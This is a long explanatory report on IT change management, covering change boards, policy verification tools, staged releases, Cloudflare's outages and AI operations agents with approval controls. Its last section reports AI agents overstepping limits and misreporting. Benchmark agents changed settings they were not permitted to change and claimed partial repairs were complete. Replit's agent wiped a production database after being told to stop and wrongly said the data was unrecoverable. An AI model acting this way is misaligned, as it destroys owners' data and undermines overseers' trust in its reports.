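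*FCA Publishes Report on Implementing Technology Change* (2021), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, says that boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, reports that the FCA saw a tendency towards "rubber-stamping", often without any challenge. The approval rate alone doesn't show that reviews were lax, because most major changes caused no incident and even a board with perfect foresight would have approved them. The frequent lack of challenge is better evidence that boards weren't examining changes closely.

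The boards may not have had time to review each change closely. The average firm made 35,000 changes in the year, according to The Full FX's *FCA Highlights Risks of Technological Change*. If 8% were major, as the table implies, that is about 54 a week. A single board meeting for two hours a week would have a little over two minutes for each, though large firms probably have several boards.

The FCA review also supports formal oversight, since firms whose governance arrangements had been in place longer had higher success rates, as Regulation Tomorrow reports. Forrester's *The New Change Management* found that effective change management correlated strongly with better availability, but referring every change to a board did not. Both results are correlations and could reflect better-run firms in general. Together with DORA's findings, they suggest that boards are most useful when they focus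 on a few risky changes.

A board can coordinate changes across teams, which would be hard for a reviewer within one team to do. Regulators often require that someone other than the author approve a change. A colleague can meet that requirement but may not know that another team plans to work on the same network that night. A board that sees both plans can schedule them at different times, which would have made Rogers's fault easier to find. DORA accepts this coordinating role. It is probably most valuable where systems are so tightly connected that one team's change can easily break another team's service.

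### Reviewers with more to read

AI tools have increased the amount of work that reaches reviewers. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) again surveyed technology workers, nearly 5,000 of them, between 13 June and 21 July 2025, according to Splunk's *State of DevOps 2025*. In Google Cloud's (2025) summary of the results, greater use of AI was still associated with less stable delivery. Teams with loosely connected systems and fast feedback gained from AI, while teams with tightly connected systems and slow processes gained little or nothing.

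*The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026) describes a model from a 2026 DORA report on the financial return from AI, in which the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after AI adoption. If a team also went from 1,000 changes to 1,500, its failures would rise from 50 to 90.

Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports much larger effects, based on the company's own records of software teams. In its 2026 figures, developers who made heavier use of AI each merged 16.2% more pull requests, and those pull requests were 51.3% larger, which implies about 76% more code to review per developer. Median review time per pull request rose by 441%, and incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%.

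The rise in incidents is far greater than in DORA's model, and Faros sells software for measuring engineering teams, so its figures need caution. Longer review times don't show that reviewers read more carefully, since a pull request may spend most of that time waiting. The figures are reasonable evidence of a growing queue, but they don't show what share of defects reviewers caught.

Reviewers may also be less likely to question a large change when it arrives as many small requests. They might question one request to admit fifty suppliers but approve fifty requests to admit one supplier each, especially if the requests arrive over three years and go to different people.

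### Approval by bots and models

One response to the queue is to let software approve changes. Morgan Lewis reports that the FCA review encouraged firms to automate approval of smaller operational changes. According to Metro State's policy, ITIL now allows automated tests to replace a board for some changes. ServiceNow, which sells change management software, proposes written policies that let teams approve changes without a board while still satisfying auditors. Amazon added review rules after its own incidents, which are described in the section on agents with cloud and operations access.

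A program that approves changes by fixed rules applies the same test to the fiftieth supplier as to the first, whereas a human reviewer may tire. But if the rule allows any single address that belongs to a registered supplier, all fifty will pass. The program could also count the existing entries, but only if someone adds that check.

A language model reviewing a change can consider more than a fixed rule can, including the history of a file, but it may miss the same flaws as the author. If an author and a reviewer each miss 10% of flaws independently, 1% get past both. If the same model writes and reviews the code and misses the same flaws each time, 10% get past both. Using a second copy of the model as the reviewer would then satisfy the rule that authors may not approve their own changes, but it would provide little of the protection the rule is meant to give.

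### Limits on the total

Organisations can also set controls on what approved changes leave behind. The simplest is an expiry date on every exception. The shop's firewall file could include one, along with the team responsible:

```
database_firewall:
  port: 5432
  allow_from:
    - web-1
    - web-2
    - address: any
      expires: 2026-03-14
      owner: orders-team
```

A scheduled job would remove the entry after that date, without anyone deciding whether it was dangerous. If staff added one exception a week and each lasted 30 days, about four would be in force at any time, even if staff forgot about them. The job should act only on entries with a valid date in the past, since Cloudflare's clean-up job caused an outage by misreading an empty value. It should also warn the owner beforehand in case something still depends on the entry. Staff could also start approving renewals without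 checking them. If they renewed nine exceptions in ten this way, the average exception would last ten terms, or 300 days.

Periodic review can catch changes that nobody marked as temporary, but what it catches depends on the baseline. Suppose the load on the shop's database rises by two percentage points a month. A monthly review against the previous month's baseline would show a rise of two points every time, while a December review against January's baseline would show 22. NIST already advises organisations to keep old baselines, which makes the longer comparison possible. That comparison would also list together the five changes that opened a path to the shop's orders, giving a reviewer a better chance of spotting the path than five separate tickets would.

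A large organisation's yearly comparison may be too long to read, which is one reason to use the machine checks of the whole configuration described in the next section. Staff can also review just the ports and services. CM-7(1) in NIST's catalogue requires them to look regularly for any that the system no longer needs, and to disable them. That review would find the contractor's entry if someone asked why the database had to accept connections from everywhere.

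Pre-approved classes of change need their own limit, which FedRAMP's rules for routine changes don't set. An organisation could calculate one from the total risk it accepts. If each supplier address carries an independent 1% yearly chance of an attack, and the shop will tolerate a 10% chance overall, 1 − 0.99^*n* must stay below 0.1, which allows ten addresses. The board would review any request for an eleventh. The limit should count only addresses currently in force, so that removing an old supplier makes room for a new one.

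This argument is based on arithmetic rather than trials, and a count wouldn't reveal that the suppliers' page had begun to show customers' orders. The board could write down the facts it relied on, such as "the page shows only delivery times", and require a new assessment when one of them changes. But the team that adds orders to the page may not know that the firewall approval depends on what the page shows. If the class itself expired after, say, one year, someone would at least have to check those facts again.

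## Checking the whole configuration and releasing changes in stages

When a board records why it approved something, such as "the page shows only delivery times", people have to reread the note later. A program can test many such facts whenever someone proposes a change. But tests before release can't cover everything that happens in a live system, so large operators also apply each change to a few machines first and watch how they behave.

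### Rules about a change and rules about the result

Policy as code means writing an organisation's rules as programs that accept or reject proposed changes. The shop could have a rule that rejects any edit adding "any address" to a firewall. That rule would have stopped the contractor's entry, and the developer would have learned within seconds which line to fix. It would also have rejected the forgotten login port in the five-change example. But the shop's website has to accept visitors from any address, so the staff would need exceptions to the rule, and they could easily have made one to open a login port for one night.

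Many such rules check only the edit itself. In the usual notation for internet address ranges, 0.0.0.0/0 means all addresses, 0.0.0.0/1 means the lower half, and 128.0.0.0/1 means the upper half. Suppose the shop's rule searches each edit for 0.0.0.0/0. If one engineer gives the lower half access to the database and a colleague later gives the upper half access, both edits pass and the database is open to every address.

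An invariant is a property that must hold of the whole configuration after every change, such as "no stranger can get from the internet to the orders database". To test it, a program computes the configuration that the change would produce and checks it for violations. The second engineer's edit would fail this test, however it was worded. The same software can often enforce both kinds of rule, provided someone gives it the complete resulting configuration as well as the edit.

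### How Batfish models a network

Batfish is an open-source tool that tests networks of routers and firewalls. It reads the devices' configuration files, so engineers can test a change before any device receives it. It works in four steps:

1. It translates each manufacturer's format into a common model of connections, routing settings and filters.
2. It simulates the routing messages that the devices would send one another, until their routes stop changing.
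3. It works out from those routes where each device would forward traffic.
4. It calculates what would happen to every possible packet, treating packets that the network handles alike as one group.

If an engineer asks whether any packet from the internet can reach the database, Batfish either reports that none can or gives an example packet and its route.

The simulation is necessary because a device's routes depend on its neighbours' settings. When Rogers deleted a filter on some of its routers, core routers elsewhere in the network crashed. A simulation could have shown the extra routes reaching the core routers, but engineers would still have needed to know how many routes those routers could hold.

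Cloud customers have no router files to analyse. *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks* (Backes et al.) describes a tool for them called Tiros, which expresses the rules of AWS networking in logic and uses existing theorem provers to check whether a customer's network meets its requirements.

If the shop asked only about packets, it would miss the path to its orders, because the attacker would open a new connection from test-1. To find it, the shop would have to ask which machines strangers can log in to, and then what those machines and their access roles can reach.

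### How Zelkova turns a policy into logic

Some AWS customers check their access policies by searching for suspicious patterns, such as a wildcard that admits everyone. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues point out in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* that such searches can be wrong because they don't fully account for what a policy means. Their tool, Zelkova, translates the policy into a logical formula and gives it to an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none.

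Suppose the shop's storage area contains a folder of product photographs and a file called orders.csv. Its policy has two lines, in a simplified notation:

```
allow  anyone     read  every file
deny   suppliers  read  orders.csv
```

The owner wants something narrower, and writes it as a second policy:

```
allow  anyone      read  photos/*
allow  accountant  read  orders.csv
```

Each request comes from a person, *p*, who wants to read a file, *r*. Under AWS's rule that some line must allow a request and none may deny it, the policy in force, *F*, and the policy the owner wants, *W*, become:

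*F* = not (*p* is a supplier and *r* is orders.csv)

*W* = (*r* is in photos) or (*p* is the accountant and *r* is orders.csv)

The policy in force is safe if every request that satisfies *F* also satisfies *W*. The solver looks for values of *p* and *r* that make *F* true and *W* false, which would be a counterexample. A stranger's request for orders.csv is a counterexample. *F* is true because the stranger isn't a supplier, and *W* is false because the file isn't a photograph and the stranger isn't the accountant.

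Suppose an engineer changes "every file" to "photos/*". *F* is now true only for photographs, and *W* is true for all of those, so the solver proves that no counterexample exists. The proof covers every possible person and file name, including ones nobody would think to test. But the accountant can no longer read the orders. The engineer can find that mistake by reversing the comparison to look for requests that satisfy *W* but not *F*.

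Backes and colleagues report that AWS runs Zelkova many millions of times a day and that the tool answers 99% of questions about real policies in under 160 milliseconds. That speed isn't guaranteed for every policy, because wildcards put the general problem in a class called PSPACE-complete, whose hardest cases computer scientists expect to take impractically long.

Checking policies one at a time can also give the wrong answer. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a role called Ace that requests to read a file belonging to a different AWS account. The file's policy admits Ace's account without naming Ace, so on its own it appears to refuse the request. But AWS allows the request if a policy in Ace's account also gives Ace permission, because an account can pass its access on to its roles. A tool that required each policy to admit Ace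 separately would wrongly report that Ace had no access.

Barnett and colleagues built a model that includes this delegation. They tested it against AWS's authorisation software and public documentation, using cases designed to cover every combination of policies that the software handles differently. The unusual cases led AWS to amend the documentation, so a customer who had built a checker from the earlier text might have copied its gaps.

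### What a proof depends on

Someone has to state the invariant before it can be checked, and *Access Control Verification for Everyone* notes that few customers have the skills to do so formally. AWS's Access Analyzer instead reports who has access, and the customer decides which findings are intended. According to *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, the software reduces a complicated policy to a short list of statements about who can reach a resource. For the shop's original policy, the list might include "anyone except suppliers can read orders.csv", which the owner would be more likely to question than the policy itself.

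AWS also offers a ready-made invariant, that a resource must not be public. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) explains that a policy should refer to a limited number of trusted parties, and that AWS considers the policy public if it gives access to anyone else. The customer doesn't have to supply any information. Ranges of internet addresses are difficult to handle because counting every address as a separate party can make a policy look public.

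These tools suit mistakes that many customers make, but they don't come with the shop's own rule that its web servers must be in different data centres. If Access Analyzer had flagged the contractor's week of access, the developer would have confirmed that it was intended. That would have been true only for that week, which is why confirmations need expiry dates as much as exceptions do.

A proof also applies only to what the model includes. Zelkova can prove that a policy denies public access, but that proof would not cover a coding error that lets callers bypass an access control, which is how the Optus breach began. Batfish can show that a connection is possible, but not whether the server at the other end can handle the load.

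Finally, the configuration may change between the check and the release, as it did when two engineers each proposed retiring one of the shop's web servers. An invariant requiring at least one server would stop the second proposal only if the program tested it against files that already included the first. The simplest way to ensure this is to put approved changes in a queue and test each one together with everything ahead of it. At 160 milliseconds a check, the queue could process about 540,000 changes a day, compared with 144 if each check took ten minutes.

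### Releasing a change in stages

In a staged release, operators apply a change to a small part of the system, wait, and extend it to more machines only while health measurements stay good. Engineers call the first group of machines the canary. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta decides whether a group is healthy. A fixed-threshold check might fail if processors are more than 90% busy. A comparison check measures machines with the change against similar ones without it, so an evening rush doesn't cause a false alarm because it affects both groups. If a check fails, most of Meta's release systems automatically restore the previous version (a rollback), while others pause and call an engineer.

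The value of stages depends on their size and on how long the operator waits between them. Suppose a company has 1,000 servers and releases a faulty change that, once triggered, stops every server that has it. The company takes ten minutes to notice the failure and roll back the change. It starts the release in the morning, and traffic peaks in the evening. The table shows the loss in server-minutes, where one server-minute is one server down for one minute.

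| Release plan | Fault appears at once | Fault appears at the daily peak | Fault appears at the yearly sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All servers together | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 servers for 10 minutes, 100 for 10 minutes, then all | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 servers for a day, 100 for a day, then all | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |

Starting with ten servers cuts the loss from an immediate fault by 99%. Waiting a day before continuing does the same for a fault that appears only at peak traffic, but few companies would wait a year to catch one that appears only during the annual sale. Longer waits also cause more releases to overlap. If the company starts 50 changes a day and each takes two days to release, about 100 are partly released at any time, and different servers run different combinations of them.

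A very small first stage may not produce enough evidence to detect a faulty change. Suppose a change doubles the share of failed requests from 0.1% to 0.2%, and each server handles one request a second. In ten minutes, ten servers would normally have about 6 failures, and the faulty change would raise that to about 12. If the check stops the release at 12 or more failures, it will miss the fault almost half the time and stop about 2% of harmless changes, because the counts vary by chance. With 100 servers, the expected counts are about 60 and 120, a difference that is hard to mistake for chance.

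Two other protections limit harm when a bad change gets through. The first is last-known-good fallback, in which a program that can't read its new configuration keeps using the old one. The service stays up, but if the new configuration was meant to remove someone's access, that person still has it. The second is to divide the system into cells, independent copies that each serve some of the customers. If there are ten equal cells and a change goes to one at a time, a fault should affect about 10% of customers, provided the cells don't share something that can fail. In Microsoft's November 2026 outage, the separation between regional units failed to contain the damage.

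### Facebook's configuration system

Facebook combined most of these defences in Configerator, a system described in *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015). Thousands of engineers used it to change the site's configuration thousands of times a day. Programs checked every change against invariants, and then a colleague reviewed it. Changes affecting the website's front end were also tested automatically in an isolated copy. The last step was a staged release, which could start with 20 servers and then expand to a cluster of thousands. One possible health check was whether people using the new configuration clicked on links much less often than people using the old one.

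The staged tests took about ten minutes. The change then reached hundreds of thousands of servers around the world in about 15 seconds. Each server kept a copy of its configuration on disk, so programs could keep running with old settings even if every part of Configerator failed.

*Facebook Configuration Management (Six)*, a summary of the same research by Continuous Delivery 2.0, reports that automation accounted for 39% of all submissions and that 16% of high-impact incidents over three months were related to configuration management. Google attributed 31% of its outages to configuration releases, but the two companies defined their categories differently, so the lower figure doesn't show that Facebook's defences worked better.

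The summary also describes individual failures. In one, the staged test stopped a change that was flooding servers with log messages. In another, the test failed, but an engineer released the change anyway, and programs crashed because of a subtle timing fault.

### When health checks raise false alarms

Engineers are more likely to override a test that often fails when nothing is wrong. @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, a later account by a Meta engineer, explains why adding tests makes this problem worse. When someone proposes a configuration change, a program called AutoCanary finds the services that use that configuration and runs each one's staged test. All the tests have to pass, so each added test makes a false alarm more likely.

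In the engineer's hypothetical example, going from three tests to six cuts a harmless change's chance of passing from 86% to 23%. Most of the drop comes from one unreliable test, and skipping it raises the chance to 76%. To find such tests, Meta regularly runs each one on a configuration that no program uses, so any failure must be a false alarm. AutoCanary skips tests that fail this way too often. The engineer knows of one large incident since Meta introduced this system that a skipped test might have caught. AutoCanary covered more than 80% of the services whose failure could cause a large incident.

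KL and colleagues report that Meta cut its false positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year. Owners could replay a proposed check against 30 days of past data to see which incidents it would have caught and which false alarms it would have raised. Improving the default checks helped most, because most owners never changed them. Two senior engineers reviewed 500 randomly chosen failures and found that the reported rate was only slightly too low.

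This is good evidence that the alarms became more trustworthy, but it doesn't show whether Meta still caught as many real faults. The easiest way to reduce false alarms is to loosen the checks. KL and colleagues recognise this trade-off and estimate how many real faults each check catches, but they don't publish an overall figure. They also found that checks go out of date as services change and the checks' owners turn to other work, so a check can decay in the same way as the configuration it protects.

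### What passes through every stage

A staged test has to finish in a reasonable time. In a 2016 blog review of the Facebook research, also titled *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook*, the reviewer asked whether the tests would catch errors that develop slowly, such as memory leaks, in which a program gradually uses up a machine's memory. Ten years later, KL and colleagues write that some faults appear only after hours of traffic, while other releases wait in the queue.

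Comparison checks don't catch small changes that add up, because the machines without the new change already have all the earlier ones. If each change makes pages load 2% slower and the check tolerates 3%, 35 changes can double the loading time without failing a comparison. A fixed limit on loading time, which Meta's checks can also include, would prevent this.

Widening access doesn't affect the usual health measurements. All five changes that exposed the shop's orders would have passed a staged release, because an open login port causes no errors and slows nothing down.

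Latent defects, such as the one in Microsoft's July 2026 gateway update, pass when the conditions that trigger them don't occur during the release.

### Cloudflare's two outages in 2025

Cloudflare was already releasing new software in stages when two configuration changes disrupted its network. Each release went first to staff, then to free customers, and then to everyone else. Configuration changes, however, went to every server within seconds.

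The first outage began on 18 November 2025. This account follows Cloudflare (2025). One of Cloudflare's services uses a model to score web requests by how likely they are to come from bots, and a file lists the traits, or features, that the model uses. Because attackers change tactics quickly, Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network.

At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database that produced the file. The query that listed the features didn't specify which of two internal databases to read. With the new permissions, it returned entries from both, including duplicates. The software that read the file had room for 200 features and normally used about 60. When the longer file exceeded the limit, the software crashed instead of rejecting it. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, which would give only about 120 features, so its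 account doesn't fully explain how the file passed 200. Websites began returning errors at about 11:20, and most traffic didn't recover until 14:30.

The engineers were changing the permissions gradually, one part of the database cluster at a time, but this protected nobody because the file went everywhere at once. The gradual change also made the fault harder to diagnose. Each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the cluster ran the query, so the network kept failing and recovering, and staff first suspected an attack. A health check on the database would probably have passed, since the query was returning accurate information about everything it could now read.

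Fast distribution also helped end the outage. Engineers finished testing an older file at 14:24 and had a correct one running worldwide by 14:30. An operator that slows the release of new configuration therefore still needs a quick way to restore an earlier version known to work.

Some customers may have left emergency routing changes in place, which would be a source of drift. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected organisations, including who had approved such changes and whether there was a plan to undo them.

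The second outage came on 5 December, while Cloudflare was protecting customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers began a staged release of a change that let its firewall inspect larger requests. They noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the new size. The tool didn't affect customers' traffic, so they turned it off with a second change, made through the global configuration system.

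To turn it off, they followed the standard procedure and used a switch designed for disabling faulty firewall rules. Nobody had used the switch on this type of rule before. The older version of Cloudflare's software skipped the rule as intended but then tried to read the result the rule would have produced. That error had been in the code for years. Requests making up about 28% of Cloudflare's traffic failed for 25 minutes.

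The more substantial change was released in stages, but the outage came from the second change, which looked trivial. The outage affected 28% of traffic for 25 minutes, which is equivalent to losing all traffic for 7 minutes. If the second change had first gone to a representative 1% of servers and taken just as long to reverse, the equivalent loss would have been about 4 seconds.

### The "Fail Small" programme and the outage of February 2026

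On 19 December, Cloudflare announced a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small", which took priority over all other work. *Code Orange* (2025) set out three aims: to put configuration changes through the same staged release as software, to make systems fail sensibly, such as by falling back on validated defaults when a file was corrupt, and to ensure that staff could reach their emergency tools during an outage. Cloudflare planned to use staged configuration releases for all production systems by the end of March 2026.

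The clean-up job that withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses, known as prefixes, on 20 February 2026 was part of this programme. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that Cloudflare staff had been removing prefixes by hand when customers asked. The company considered it risky to do manual work so close to live systems, so engineers wrote a task that would regularly find and remove prefixes awaiting deletion.

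The task asked Cloudflare's address database for a list using this request:

```
/v1/prefixes?pending_delete
```

The database's software returned the prefixes awaiting deletion only if pending_delete had a value, such as "true". In this case the value was empty, so the software ignored pending_delete and returned every prefix, and the task began deleting them all.

Engineers had reviewed the code and tested the steps a customer would take to remove a prefix. They hadn't tested the task running by itself, and their test data wasn't realistic enough to reveal the fault. The task started at 17:56 UTC and withdrew about 22 prefixes a minute until an engineer stopped it 50 minutes later, at 18:46. At that rate it would have taken more than three hours to withdraw all 4,306 prefixes that customers had brought, so the damage was limited mainly because the task worked through the list one piece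 at a time.

Customers could restore about 800 of the prefixes themselves or had them back by early evening. The task had also deleted the settings that connected roughly 300 others to Cloudflare's services. Engineers had to resend those settings to every machine, which took until 23:03.

The programme was two months old, and its protections didn't yet cover the address database, where changes still took effect across the network immediately. Engineers were still working on staged releases and better correctness checks for the database, and on a system for saving snapshots of the configuration, which would have let them quickly restore an earlier one. The company had therefore automated a risky manual process before limiting what the automation could do. A person removing prefixes by hand would probably have stopped on seeing a list of more than four thousand.

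A limit on the number of deletions would have been simpler than a staged release and might have been better protection. The task removed 22 prefixes a minute, about 0.5% of customers' prefixes, which might not show up quickly in a network-wide average even though the loss was total for the customers affected. If the task had needed approval to remove more than 50 prefixes an hour, it would have stopped within about three minutes. Cloudflare has since planned a safeguard of this kind, which would halt changes that happen too fast or too widely.

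Cloudflare announced that the programme was complete in spring 2026, after an emergency drill on 7 April with more than 200 staff. Its main product is Snapstone, a system that packages a configuration change, releases it gradually, monitors the results and rolls it back automatically if they are bad. Teams can use it for anything from a data file like November's to a switch like December's. If the bot-scoring software receives a file it can't read, it now keeps the old one or, if there isn't one, lets traffic through without a score. Letting traffic through is sensible when only a bot score is missing, but it would be dangerous for the firewall in front of the shop's database.

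Cloudflare has also begun dividing its systems into separate copies for different groups of customers. The service that runs customers' own programs now receives changes in stages, starting with a copy that handles only free customers. In one week, the company began more than 50 releases this way, many of them overlapping. To keep engineers from undoing these improvements, it wrote mandatory coding rules. AI reviewers flag any code that may break the rules so that a person can check it.

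Cloudflare says the finished work would have prevented both 2025 outages. This is plausible because in each case the fault appeared as soon as a server received the change, and staged release works best on faults like that. The result is somewhat narrower than planned, since configuration changes now go out gradually "in most cases" and not on all production systems. Cloudflare doesn't mention the February outage in the announcement or say whether the address database now uses Snapstone.

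## Agents with cloud and operations access

Cloudflare's clean-up task followed fixed steps, so an engineer who read its code closely enough could have predicted that it would delete every prefix. An operations agent picks each command after seeing the result of the last one, and the same request may produce different commands on different days. Its owners can't predict what it will do by reading its code, so they have to limit what it can reach and decide which actions a person must approve.

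When an alarm goes off, an operations agent looks for the cause in logs, measurements and recent changes. It then proposes a repair, which some products also let it carry out. AWS and Microsoft sell agents built for this work. Many engineers instead give their own credentials to a general coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. The best-known accidents all involve coding agents, not the specialised products.

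### What AWS and Microsoft let their agents change

AWS DevOps Agent left its public preview at the end of March 2026, and at first it could only investigate. AWS advises customers to give it read-only permissions for investigations. Classmethod's *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026* (2026) notes that versions 8 and 9 of AWS's ready-made policy for the agent added read-only access to several services. Customers who use that policy received the additions without editing anything.

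On 25 August 2026 AWS gave the agent the ability to make changes. *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (Takayama, 2026) describes a test from the same week. The customer first assigns the agent an access role for changes. AWS's ready-made policy for this role, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, allows almost every action on every resource, except in the services that manage identities, accounts and credentials. Because the policy lists only what it excludes, it will also cover most services that AWS launches later.

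The agent never has all of these permissions at once. Before each change, it waits for a person to approve or reject the request, as AWS's *ApprovalAction* describes. If the person approves, AWS issues temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation on the approved resource. The operation must also be on a list that AWS maintains. Even if the role permits it and a person approves, the agent refuses to delete resources, change the boundaries that limit a role's permissions, or start a machine or program that has its own access role.

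In one test, Takayama deleted the firewall rule that let an application reach its database, and the agent correctly proposed putting the rule back. AWS blocked the repair because adding an inbound firewall rule wasn't on its list of allowed actions. In another test, the agent restored a missing network route after Takayama pressed Approve.

These limits would have prevented the agent from making several of the five changes that exposed the shop's orders. It couldn't have opened test-1's login port or given the test network access to the database, because both require changing inbound firewall rules, and it couldn't have edited test-1's access role. But it could have recommended any of these changes to an engineer, who could have made them by hand. AWS may also add to the list of permitted actions, and customers who want quick repairs will probably ask it to.

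Azure SRE Agent is named after site reliability engineering, the job of keeping services running. Microsoft says the agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool that its permissions allow. Microsoft's *Run modes* describes two approval settings. In Review mode, the agent proposes an infrastructure change and an administrator approves or denies it. In Autonomous mode, the agent makes the change and reports it afterwards.

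The agent itself starts in Review mode, but incident response plans and scheduled tasks default to Autonomous. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, so a team that keeps the default in a production response plan goes against that advice. Review mode covers only infrastructure operations, so the agent can send emails or query outside data without approval unless the team adds its own controls.

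When the agent lacks a permission, it can ask an administrator to let it use theirs for one operation. Microsoft explains that the agent doesn't keep the permission afterwards. This is a good defence against permission creep because nobody has to remember to revoke the permission. It also means that an agent with read-only permissions can make changes whenever an administrator agrees.

Microsoft suggests watching the agent in Review mode for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous mode for the patterns that staff consistently approve. Those patterns then become something like standard changes. As with the early phases of the Rogers upgrade, a run of successes is weak evidence that the next change is safe, and a month is too short to reveal harm that builds up over a year.

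### How well agents do operations work

Researchers test these agents by breaking a trial system and asking them to diagnose or repair it. The first such tests used loose criteria for a successful repair. In AIOpsLab, the Microsoft Research test on which RIVA was tried, a repair succeeds if every service is running afterwards. In ITBench, a 2025 test, it succeeds if the alert clears. The engineer's change at two in the morning, which opened the shop's database to any address, would have counted as a successful repair in both tests.

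*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) presents a stricter test and compares it with earlier ones. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that have to look after a system continuously. The scores below come from different models and years, so they can't be ranked against each other.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What counts as success | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
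| AIOpsLab | 48 | Detecting, locating or explaining a fault, or getting every service running | 43.8% for RIVA when it checked each property twice |
| ITBench-AA | 59 | Naming the right cause from recorded data | Under 50% for leading models |
| SREGym | 90 | For repairs, the fault is gone and the system is healthy | Up to 78.5% |
| DBA-Bench | 106 | Repairing a database safely | 17.9% for the best automated method, 93.4% for human administrators |
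| Incident-Arena | 20 | The repair works under load, lasts, and changes nothing it shouldn't | 64.3% for the best set-up |
| SRE-Marathon | About 60 faults a run | Noticing, diagnosing and repairing each fault | 41.3 points out of 100 |

Each Incident-Arena task runs a realistic application, such as an online shop, on a Kubernetes cluster with steady traffic and one or more planted faults. The agent has an hour, after which test programs measure the service under load for three minutes and restart it or trigger the fault again. The programs also check that the agent left protected data intact and changed only what the task allowed. Fu and colleagues tested ten models this way, for a total of 3,000 attempts.

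OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 59% of the time when averaged over its reasoning settings, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 54%. Across all ten models, a little over a third of attempts passed. Longer reasoning helped little. For the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the cost more than doubled.

In 448 attempts, about 15% of the total, the agent changed a setting that the task didn't permit it to change. In 261 of the 439 such attempts with records, the agent changed a part of the system other than the one at fault. In another 57, it changed the right setting by too much. The agents couldn't see the checks, so they may not have known that some of these settings were off limits.

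In 782 attempts, the agent's change was in place when it finished but didn't survive a restart or the next occurrence of the trigger, much as a console fix disappears at the next apply. On tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the necessary repair 595 times, and in 549 of those cases they reported that the work was complete.

Agents often found the right repair but still failed the task. They took their first correct step after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 attempts they carried out every step of the reference solution, yet 41% of those attempts failed. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped before the service had recovered, and in most of the rest it broke a safety rule. In 38 cases, the agent fixed a database's connection limit and then raised it past its safe ceiling.

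Agents that made no further changes after a full repair passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that kept making changes. Fu and colleagues conclude that agents should check the service under load and otherwise leave a correct repair alone. That advice seems sound, but the comparison may exaggerate its value, because an agent is more likely to keep changing things when the service still looks unhealthy. The tests also cover only three applications, and 13 of the 20 tasks use the same one.

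SRE-Marathon more closely resembles a working shift. The agent wakes every two minutes for 90 minutes. New faults arrive only during the first 60 minutes, and on average about six are active at once. For each fault, the agent earns a third of a point each for matching the alerts to an incident, naming the faulty part and its cause, and repairing it. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. The runner-up, at 33.5, used fixed rules and no language model. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time.

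The repair figure probably understates what agents can do. Each fault disappeared on its own after 4 to 12 minutes, and the agent could work for less than two minutes at a time. Tian and colleagues also used inexpensive models and budgeted less than $8 a run. One of the simpler agents fully handled 16.7% of the faults when given only five, compared with none on the long runs, but the short runs differed in other ways too.

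Two other results depend less on speed. With one of the two models, four methods left users with a quarter to a half more failed or slow requests than if the agent had done nothing. Of the changes made by that simple agent, 22% to 35% affected services outside the incident it was working on. No agent attempted an operation the rules explicitly forbade, such as deleting the whole trial environment. This suggests that agents are better at obeying explicit prohibitions than at limiting their changes to what an incident needs. Fu and colleagues cite another study with a similar finding, in which coding agents given vague operations instructions overstepped their limits in 56% to 68% of runs.

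In November, OpenAI published figures from its own staff's work in *Research acceleration* (2026). It estimated that between August and mid-October its agents succeeded without human help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems. The estimate was 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). In October, agents completed 46% of all research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, though OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. The gap between 79% and 25% fits the benchmarks, where agents also do better at noticing problems than at making changes that work. But the two figures cover different kinds of work, and neither measures changes to infrastructure.

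### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and posting about it on X. Although he had told the agent to stop making changes, it ran a command that wiped the production database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and more than a thousand companies. The agent told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored, but Replit's rollback feature restored it.

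The instruction to stop existed only in the conversation, so the agent still had permission to change the database. Replit had also not separated the development and production databases. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, apologised and announced that the company would separate them automatically.

### Amazon's Cost Explorer and the dispute over its cause

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, failed in one region. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to employees who spoke to the newspaper, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and Kiro had chosen to delete and recreate the environment.

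Amazon replied a day later that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It said the event affected one service in one of 39 regions and that it received no customer enquiries. Amazon called the newspaper's report of a second event involving AI "entirely false". It nevertheless added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

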